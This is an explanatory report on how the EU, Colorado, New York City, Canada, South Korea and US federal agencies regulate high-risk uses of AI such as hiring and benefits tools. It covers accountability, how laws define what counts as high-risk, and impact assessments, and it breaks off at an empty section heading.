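# How Governments Regulate High-Risk Uses of AI, and Why Public Oversight Still Falls Short

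## High-risk uses of AI and what accountability for them means

A high-risk use of AI is one that carries extra legal duties because it can seriously affect people's safety, rights or opportunities. These uses are usually in hiring, lending, insurance, housing, education, health care, welfare and policing. Some laws use the terms "high-impact" or "consequential decision" instead. Since about 2016, governments in Europe, North America and Asia have required organisations in these fields to assess a system's possible effects on people, commission an audit of it, or keep a person in charge of it.

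This report covers particular uses of AI, even when the system is as simple as a statistical score that decides who gets a loan. Lawmakers have mostly written separate rules for the dangers of the most capable models themselves. The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. South Korea can place additional duties on systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The use of a large language model is high-risk when, for example, an employer has it rank job applicants.

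### One rejected application

Suppose a woman applies for a job in an insurance company's claims department. Four hundred people apply, and the insurer uses software to score each application from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens the fifty highest-scoring applications and invites eight people to an interview. The woman ranks 212th, so nobody reads her application, and a week later she receives a standard rejection email.

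The company that developed the scoring software and sells it under its own name is the provider, which US laws usually call the developer. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The recruiter is the human reviewer, who could have opened file 212 and overruled the score. An auditor may have compared the scores of men and women or of different ethnic groups, as New York City requires for hiring tools. A regulator can investigate. In Colorado that will be the attorney general, and in the EU a national market surveillance authority. A court becomes involved if somebody sues. The applicant is the affected person. She probably knows the least of all of them, and may never learn that a score existed unless the insurer tells her.

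### An actor that answers to a forum

Research on AI regulation often starts from a definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, not software. The word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough to establish whether a given body was accountable. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, which are occasionally positive.

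Bovens describes three stages (informing, debating and judging) and attaches the consequences to the last. For AI it helps to count the consequences separately, because the body that reaches a judgement often lacks the power to act on it. That gives four steps:

1. Outsiders get information. In the example, someone outside the insurer learns that a tool ranked the applicants, and on what grounds.
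2. They can question it. They can ask why the tool marks down a gap in employment, and press for more if the answer is thin.
3. They can judge it. They can find that the ranking was unlawful or inaccurate, or that nothing was wrong with it.
4. Consequences follow. The insurer pays a fine, reconsiders the application, drops the tool or takes a beating in the press.

Bovens interprets the last step generously, requiring only that the actor could face consequences, even if it never does. These consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman or a national audit office usually exposes a failure and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. A journalist who investigates a hiring tool can therefore be a forum too, though a weak one, since the insurer may decline to answer.

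The chain behind the rejected application also shows what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what, and conduct results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A purchased scoring tool makes this worse because the people involved now work for two companies. The provider knows how it trained the software but may never see whom the insurer rejected, while the insurer knows whom it rejected but may be unable to explain how the score was produced. To address this split, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require a developer to give each deployer a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it.

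Some scholars think accountability requires more than an actor and a forum. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) point out that developers largely control what anyone knows about their systems, and have reason to stay ignorant of harms they might have to pay for. When a regulator leaves oversight to companies, its goals tend to drift towards theirs. Metcalf and colleagues therefore add the public as a third party that can hold the regulator to account, mainly through the courts.

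Bovens's scheme partly allows for this. It treats a minister as a forum for civil servants and as an actor before parliament, and it includes accountability to interest groups and clients. But Bovens left open whether such groups are full forums, because they often cannot judge or sanction anyone. The disagreement is therefore more about who should have the power to judge and sanction than about the concept of accountability, and most AI laws give that power to a regulator.

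### The public oversight gap

The public oversight gap is the difference between what the law requires organisations to do and what regulators, courts, legislatures, the press and affected people can see, contest and sanction. We can use the four steps to locate the gap for any legal duty, by checking whether what the duty produces reaches someone outside the organisation, whether that person can question it and reach a finding, and whether any consequences follow.

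If the rejected applicant were in Colorado after 1 January 2027, when the state's new act begins to bind companies, the insurer would have to send her a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it within thirty days. She could also request a human review, which the insurer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act, the attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give a company sixty days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. The act gives her no new right to sue. She would get a fair amount of information and some chance to question it, but judgement and consequences under the act would rest largely with the attorney general. The disclosures would cover her own case, but not how the tool treated the other 399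 applicants, which she would need to know to suspect discrimination.

Accountability can also fail at the last step. European regulators obtained information about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, judged its conduct and fined it under the EU's data protection law. The company has no establishment or assets in the EU and did not comply. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 43 real disputes over AI that it analyses with Bovens's model. It sorts the challenged organisations' responses into six kinds: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting people's means of complaint, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and delaying or making strategic concessions. Avoiding scrutiny blocks the first step of the model, restricting complaints blocks the second, and delay postpones the fourth. The researchers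 chose well-documented and prominent cases, so the study shows how organisations resist accountability but not how often, and its sample is unlikely to include disputes that organisations blocked at the first step.

### Transparency, liability and internal compliance

Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. An employer that posts an error rate on its website is being transparent, but it doesn't have to answer to anyone about the figure. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which gives forums information but doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications. They call transparency on its own "publication without consequence" and criticize the literature for using "accountability" interchangeably with transparency, explainability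 and liability.

Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm, usually with money. A court that enforces it acts as a forum for accountability, and damages are one possible consequence, but liability and accountability can each exist without the other. A company may settle a claim without explaining anything, and a regulator may obtain a full explanation and publish a damning finding before anyone has proved a loss. Liability also generally requires an injured claimant. Metcalf and colleagues cite Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in a case involving facial recognition. Williams could sue because he was arrested, but the biased data on which developers train such systems would not have been enough on its own. The applicant in 212th place would have an even harder case, because she would struggle to show that a fair ranking would have got her the job.

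Internal compliance means an organisation checks itself. For example, the US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets rules for federal agencies. Before an agency uses a high-impact system, someone who did not help develop it must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature is a sensible response to the problem of many hands because it makes one person answerable for a decision that many people contributed to. But the reviewer works for the agency, and the official who signs usually does too.

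The boundary is not always this sharp. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about algorithms, notes that internal and external demands are likely to overlap, for instance when a company's lawyers align its practices with what outside auditors expect. The same file can serve both purposes, and it contributes to accountability once it reaches a forum that can use it. Canada's federal government is a borderline case. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the results of their impact assessments, so outsiders get information. But if a department ignores the directive, the consequences come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers outside the department but inside the government.

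### Three borrowed instruments

Lawmakers rely mainly on impact assessments, audits and human oversight, and they took all three from older fields.

An impact assessment is a document, written before an organisation uses a system, that describes the system's purpose, the people affected, the risks and the planned safeguards. It is modelled on environmental review. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must study the effects of a project such as a dam or a highway before they approve it, and opponents can ask a court to find the study inadequate. Metcalf and colleagues want AI law to allow the same kind of challenge to impact assessments.

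In an audit, someone independent examines a system against a stated criterion. This is modeled on the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules and signs an opinion for investors to rely on. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping and to 1085, when William I ordered England's property holders to give a count of what they owned.

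Human oversight is a person's power to understand, question, override or stop a system when it produces a particular output. The idea draws heavily on safety engineering, where an operator watches a machine and can press an emergency stop. The Office of Management and Budget still uses engineering terms when it asks agencies to give high-impact AI "an appropriate fail-safe" where practicable. The analogy is limited because an AI system's errors can be harder to see than a hand trapped in a machine. For example, a recruiter cannot tell from a score of 41 alone whether the score is wrong.

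The instruments also play different roles in the four steps. Assessments and audits produce information that a forum might later use. An assessment is not yet accountability in Bovens's sense, because it comes before the conduct that the actor must answer for. Human oversight may change the decision, but outsiders have nothing to examine unless the reviewer keeps a record they can obtain.

### The main laws

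The table is current as of December 2026. Some of these instruments regulate much more than high-risk AI, and the table simplifies whom they bind.

| Law | Date | Whom it binds | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Adopted 2016, in application since May 2018 | Organisations that process personal data | Yes |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada | In effect since April 2019 | Most federal institutions | Yes |
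| Local Law 144, New York City | Enacted 2021, enforcement since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Yes |
| AI Act, EU | Published July 2024, amended 2026 | Providers and deployers, among others | In part; the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Senate Bill 24-205, Colorado | Enacted 2024 | Developers and deployers | No; legislators replaced it before it took effect |
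| Senate Bill 26-189, Colorado | Signed May 2026 | Developers and deployers | Not yet; duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | In effect since January 2026 | AI developers and deployers | Yes, with most fines and investigations on hold |
| Memorandum M-25-21, United States | Issued April 2025 | Federal agencies, for their own use of AI | Yes |

Canada's directive and the American memorandum each bind only the government that issued them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) gave departments a year, until April 2020, to comply. The American memorandum replaced one from 2024 and gave agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop put questions to 28 agencies and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that a handful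 of departments were still working on the requirements when that period ended on 3 April 2026. A person whom an agency wrongly refuses a benefit cannot rely on the memorandum itself, which "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

The rejected job applicant's protections depend a good deal on where she lives. In New York City, her prospective employer must already publish a summary of an independent bias audit. In the EU, she has rights under the GDPR if the decision rested solely on automated processing, but the AI Act's duties for hiring tools do not begin until 2 December 2027. Colorado's first act would have protected her starting on 30 June 2026, but a few weeks before then the state replaced it with what the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls a "lighter-touch" regime.

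South Korea's act already binds both AI developers and deployers, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains. But the responsible ministry has put off fact-finding investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. For now, Korean companies have little reason to expect a penalty if they neglect their legal duties.

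## How laws decide which systems count as high-risk

The special duties apply only to systems that count as high-risk. If the insurer's scoring software falls outside the AI Act's definition, its provider can sell it without the act's checks, and the insurer need not assign anyone to oversee it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the applicant in 212th place loses any protection the special rules would have given her. Much therefore depends on how the law defines "high-risk" and who applies that definition first.

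The AI Act has the most elaborate test. The software must first be an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under Article 6, it can then qualify as high-risk through either product-safety law or a list of uses.

### The product-safety route

The first route has two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the rules for medical devices. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. In an infusion pump, software that stops the flow before a patient receives an overdose is a safety component, but software that rearranges the pump's menu to save the nurse time counts as one only if its failure could endanger the patient.

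In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified and narrowed this route. Systems used only for convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation or similar purposes no longer count as safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. Lawmakers thought the old definition was unclear and could make the category broader than the risks justified.

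The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The list of uses

Hiring, credit and welfare come in by the second route, through Annex III. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
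- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each of these areas contains a closed list of uses, so a system isn't high-risk just because it works in one of them. The Commission can change the lists only through secondary legislation and under set conditions.

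The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give dozens of examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses covers software that targets job advertisements at particular people, but not software that promotes a company as a pleasant place to work without advertising a vacancy. It also excludes tools that help candidates tailor their own CVs, because the employer does not control them. It covers scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's, even when the owner personally backs the loan.

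Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so the classification does not depend on how a particular employer later uses it.

### Exemptions, profiling and self-assessment

Some listed systems do very little. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider exempt a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates as follows:

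- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level. Scoring or ranking them goes too far.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report. It may not produce a materially different result.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. A person must properly review the matter before anything changes.
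- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need. A recommendation on the individual case is no longer preparation.

The Commission wants regulators to interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a provider that meets one of them does not have to show separately that its system is harmless. A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a tool into small modules, because modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

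A listed system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. A tool that scores applicants for suitability does this, so it is always high-risk. Software that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

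The provider makes all these judgements itself, and no authority has to approve them in advance. A provider that claims an exemption must register the system in an EU database and record which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. A market surveillance authority can later demand this assessment, re-examine the system and order corrections. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. In Bovens's model, the authority is a forum that can question and judge the classification, but it will probably do so only after the system is on the market and something has prompted it to investigate.

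### Adding a human reviewer

A provider cannot make a high-risk system low-risk by having a person review its output or make the final decision. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that human involvement has "no effect on the classification" under Annex III because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which it is used. Human involvement can matter only as evidence for one of the exemptions, for example by showing that the system only does preparatory work before a person begins the real assessment.

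One of the Commission's examples is close to the insurer's tool. The software compares CVs with a job description and produces scores and a "top 5" list, which recruiters can override. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, software flags applicants as "high risk" after a background check. A caseworker is supposed to review the files, but the employer may drop flagged candidates before the review.

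This reasoning seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid the duties by giving one employee the power to override the system without expecting her to use it. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising to provide it exempted a company from the others.

The guidelines are still a draft, however, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened to comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, but no final text had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. The compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy still expects regulators to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need a well-reasoned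 written justification.

### General-purpose models that become hiring tools

Intended purpose is harder to determine for a chatbot that can write a poem or rank job applications. The draft guidelines rely on how the provider presents the product. If the provider markets it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. A clause in the terms of service that forbids use in recruitment does not exempt the system if the sales page shows a personnel department using it to sort CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers this, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It notes that many providers explicitly advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

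If the provider has excluded hiring clearly and everywhere, but the insurer still builds a CV-ranking tool on the model, the insurer becomes the provider under Article 25 because it has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The insurer must then meet all the act's requirements for providers as well as its duties as a deployer, and the original company no longer counts as the provider of that system. A company also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

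Article 25, as amended by the European Union in 2026, normally requires the original provider to help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps a model company out of the high-risk category therefore also frees it from this duty, and the insurer may have to answer for rankings from a model it cannot inspect.

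Another paragraph of the article may soften this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, about the information and access it needs. It is unclear how the two paragraphs fit together, or whether a single recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot has changed the chatbot's purpose on her employer's behalf. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

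### One CV-ranking tool under six definitions

The scope of other laws depends more on how the deployer uses the output. New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on a score, ranking or other simplified output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

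Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that its output assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The act that replaced it uses the words "materially influence". In their ordinary sense, those words require the output to have actually affected the decision, whereas under the 2024 act a potential effect was enough.

South Korea's definition of "high-impact" AI is closer to the EU's. It covers systems in listed fields, including hiring and loan screening, that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Companies make the first assessment and can ask the science ministry to confirm it. For US federal agencies, AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety.

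Suppose the insurer's recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications out of 400 and chooses interviewees from those. She says she gives more weight to the CVs than to the scores, which may be true for those 20, but the other 380 applicants are rejected on their scores alone. The table compares this with a recruiter who reads all 400 applications and treats the score as a minor factor. The federal row assumes the employer is a federal agency, and several of the answers are debatable.

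| Law | What decides the matter | She reads only the top 20 | She reads all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Listed purpose, with no exemption for profiling | High-risk | High-risk |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Score is the only factor, outweighs every other or overrules them | Covered, because of the 380 | Not covered |
| Colorado, 2024 act (replaced) | Output can alter the outcome | Covered | Probably covered |
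| Colorado, 2026 act | Output "materially influence[s]" the decision | Covered | Doubtful |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Significant effect on basic rights in a listed field | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| US federal memorandum | Output is a "principal basis" for the decision | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

The software is the same in both columns, and so is the answer in the EU, because it depends on what the provider built the tool for. In New York the answer depends on how the recruiter uses it, which outsiders cannot observe. Even in the first column, the employer can argue that the ranking only sets the order in which the recruiter reads applications, and that she stops once she has found enough good candidates. I doubt this would persuade a court, but the employer can adopt this view without asking anyone.

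### Null compliance

About five months after New York began enforcing its law, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law covered them. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool, or about 5% and 3% of the sample.

The data do not show whether the some 95% of employers without an audit report were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot tell why a report is missing. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the result to itself, which would be a violation.

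Investigators don't know how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If 20 did, the 18 audits would mean that 90% of them complied with the audit duty, but if 200 did, only 9% complied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this condition, in which investigators can count the employers that comply but cannot establish that the rest do not. The term describes what the public knows, and an individual employer may well know that it is breaking the law.

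Employers also have a motive to decide that the law doesn't cover them. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but an audit that shows a large gap between groups could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that each group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the most selected group's. Four-fifths is a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The tools may select that evenly across groups, or employers with worse results may have published nothing.

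The study is limited because it dates from the law's first months, when auditors for these tools were a new industry, and because the students could have missed notices that employers sent by email. But searching websites for longer would not solve the main problem, because the relevant facts are inside the companies.

The EU's test should leave somewhat less room for null compliance, because outsiders can compare a provider's classification with its advertising, and a provider that claims an exemption must register the system. But a provider that decides its product is not on the list doesn't need to claim an exemption, so it registers nothing. When a product is missing from the database, its provider may have judged correctly, judged wrongly or never considered the matter.

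### The case for narrow triggers

A broad definition would let fewer systems escape the rules, but more suppliers would have to pay for compliance. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A supplier with 500 customers could recover the higher figure by charging each about €81. A start-up with three customers would need more than €13,000 from each, and might leave the market to larger competitors.

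A law can also classify too many systems as high-risk. Personnel departments use software to convert file formats, remove duplicate applications and check whether a lawyer is a member of the bar. If these tools required the same documentation as a tool that ranks people, companies would spend money documenting trivial risks, and regulators would have more paperwork to search through to find the serious ones. The European Commission gives this as a reason for keeping Annex III a closed list, and it would exempt the bar-membership check as a narrow procedural task.

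These are good arguments for excluding trivial tools, but lawmakers still have to choose how. They can exclude tools by function, as the EU mostly does when it separates converting a CV from scoring one, or by how much weight a deployer gives the output, as New York does. The second approach is more precise in principle, because a score that everyone ignores harms nobody, but it depends on how much weight the employer gives the score, which the regulator usually doesn't know. A list of functions will cover some scores that recruiters ignore, but a regulator can check it against the product itself.

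## Impact assessments before a system is used

The first duty under these laws is often an impact assessment, usually written by the organisation that wants to use the system. The laws differ in how the results are used and who sees them. In Canada, a federal department's answers produce a score that determines which safeguards it must provide. In the EU, some deployers will have to send their results to a regulator. In California, companies will have to submit the full document only if a regulator asks for it.

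### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire for federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers add up to a separate score of at most 77.

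If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score is unchanged. The tool then converts the result to a percentage of 169 and assigns one of four levels: Level I (little or no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) above 75%.

The level determines many of the department's duties. The table shows the main ones in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, which the government has since amended.

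| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with every refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
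| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, a department's duties include testing for bias, consulting its lawyers and telling people how they can challenge a decision. A department can replace the expert review with a peer-reviewed journal article that sets out the system's specifications.

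### How a benefits tool drops a level

Suppose a department plans a tool that recommends whether to approve applications for a disability benefit. The maximum scores below are real, but the tool's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
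| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

A score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level III. Its mitigation score is 59 out of 77, or 77%, so there is no deduction.

The team then revisits the mitigation questions and decides that an informal arrangement for collecting staff feedback counts as a feedback mechanism, and that a planned log of overrides counts as a process. If such answers add three points, the mitigation score rises to 62, or just over 80%, so the tool deducts 13.8 points from the raw score, leaving 78.2, or 46% of the maximum. The system is now at Level II, so the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision, staff to complete a course or the head of the department to approve the system.

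The team could get the same result from the risk questions by taking eight points off its estimates of how serious and lasting the effects would be, which would lower the raw score to 84, just under 50%. It could do this without lying, because the Treasury Board Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A team that has not studied a risk therefore gets a lower score than one that has studied it and found it.

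There is a case for the deduction, since a department that already has good safeguards may need fewer compulsory ones, and 15% is too little to move a system down two levels. But the deduction applies only once a system reaches 62 mitigation points, and staff can see that threshold. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such questionnaires, notes that Canada's is the only one of them that scores answers in real time. An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invited staff to use the tool as often as they needed and stored their answers on their own computers. Repeated use helps a team compare designs, but it would equally help a team find out which answers lower the score.

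### Two assessments from one department

Two published assessments of machine-learning tools that sort employment insurance claims waiting for recalculation show how much a single answer can matter. The tools predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so the department can close the "no change" cases and officers can work on the rest.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-off sorting of old claims gave the project a raw score of 27 and rated it Level II. The department answered "yes" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. It answered "no" to the same question in a newer version of the questionnaire for a project called Machine Learning Workload, which scored 30 and was rated Level I.

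The score rose but the level fell because the versions use different scales. The newer version had a maximum raw score of 126, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, so 30 points came to 24%. Answering "yes" on public scrutiny would have raised the score to 33 points, or 26%, which is Level II. The department would then have had to get a peer review, publish a notice, and explain each refusal individually.

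This doesn't show that anyone changed the answer to lower the level. The department filed the two as separate projects, and they differ in other answers too, such as whether the tool replaced a human decision (the first) or only supported an officer (the second). Still, it is hard to see why recalculating unemployment benefits would attract intense scrutiny in one project and not in the other, and the department did not have to justify that answer on the published form.

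The newer assessment also contains little analysis of the system's effects on claimants. Eighteen of its 30 points come from questions about data, such as whether the system draws on several sources. The department rated every kind of impact on people as "little to no impact". It used the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, to answer six questions, including why the effects on people's rights, equality and privacy would be small. That paragraph describes a benefit to the department but does not explain why the effects on claimants would be small.

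In the earlier form, the department reported that the model was 90% accurate at identifying unchanged claims. It estimated that people whose claims the model wrongly closed would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. The newer form repeats the accuracy figure but omits the estimated losses. In both forms, the department reported that it had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

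### Coverage, timing and quality in Canada

The directive covers more kinds of technology than most AI laws. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive includes simple rule-based systems if they assist or replace judgement, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It covers a tool that screens CVs for public-service jobs, for example.

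The directive's gaps are mostly in its coverage. It binds about 97 institutions, but not the tax agency or the armed forces. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The directive does not apply to national security systems, although the government encourages departments to comply where they can.

Compliance started slowly. An early article, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, reported that the only assessment on file came from the Treasury Board itself. By December 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that in August 2024 nearly half of all published assessments concerned that department.

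This may mean that the immigration department automates more decisions than others, or that it is more diligent about publishing. The government's first AI register, from November 2025, does not show which. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in 42 institutions and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of these probably need no assessment because they make no decisions about anyone. But none of the register fields the paper describes records whether a system needs one, so outsiders face the same problem as the students who searched for New York's missing bias audits.

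Departments should complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, but they haven't always done so. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the only known assessment of ArriveCAN, an app for travellers entering Canada, came a year and a half after its launch. According to a consultation draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the rules on timing were unclear and departments did not have to release their peer reviews. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that amendments in 2023 required departments to publish both the assessment and the findings of the peer review before launch.

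Peer review is the main outside check on quality, but departments choose their own reviewers, under guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), and Level I systems need no review. A department's own answers therefore determine whether an expert ever checks them.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, this duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

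Article 27 therefore does not apply to most private employers. The insurer in the earlier example would have to write an assessment before using AI to price a life insurance policy, but not before using it to rank 400 job applicants.

The assessment must cover:

- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face
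- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results, using a template from the Commission's AI Office, but need not wait for approval. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases or rely on one by the provider, and must update the assessment when the facts change. The assessment is not scored and, unlike in Canada, its content does not trigger further duties.

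The public will see less than the authority does. Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Banks and insurers do not have to publish a summary, so a rejected borrower will probably not see what the bank wrote about the risk of wrongly rejecting her.

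Many of these deployers already write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which requires one when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The GDPR specifically mentions extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, so the insurer's hiring tool would very likely need one. A data protection assessment examines whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not expressly require, and the organisation must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". But the organisation normally keeps the assessment in its own files, and it must consult the data protection authority in advance only if a high risk would remain despite the safeguards.

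Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the fundamental rights impact assessment complements the data protection impact assessment where the two overlap, so a deployer does not have to write the same analysis twice. Deployers will still have to work out which assessment covers what. After pilots of a Dutch assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended clarifying how it related to the other assessments and exploring whether to align it with Article 27. It also wanted less duplication between municipalities that use the same algorithm.

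### US federal agencies

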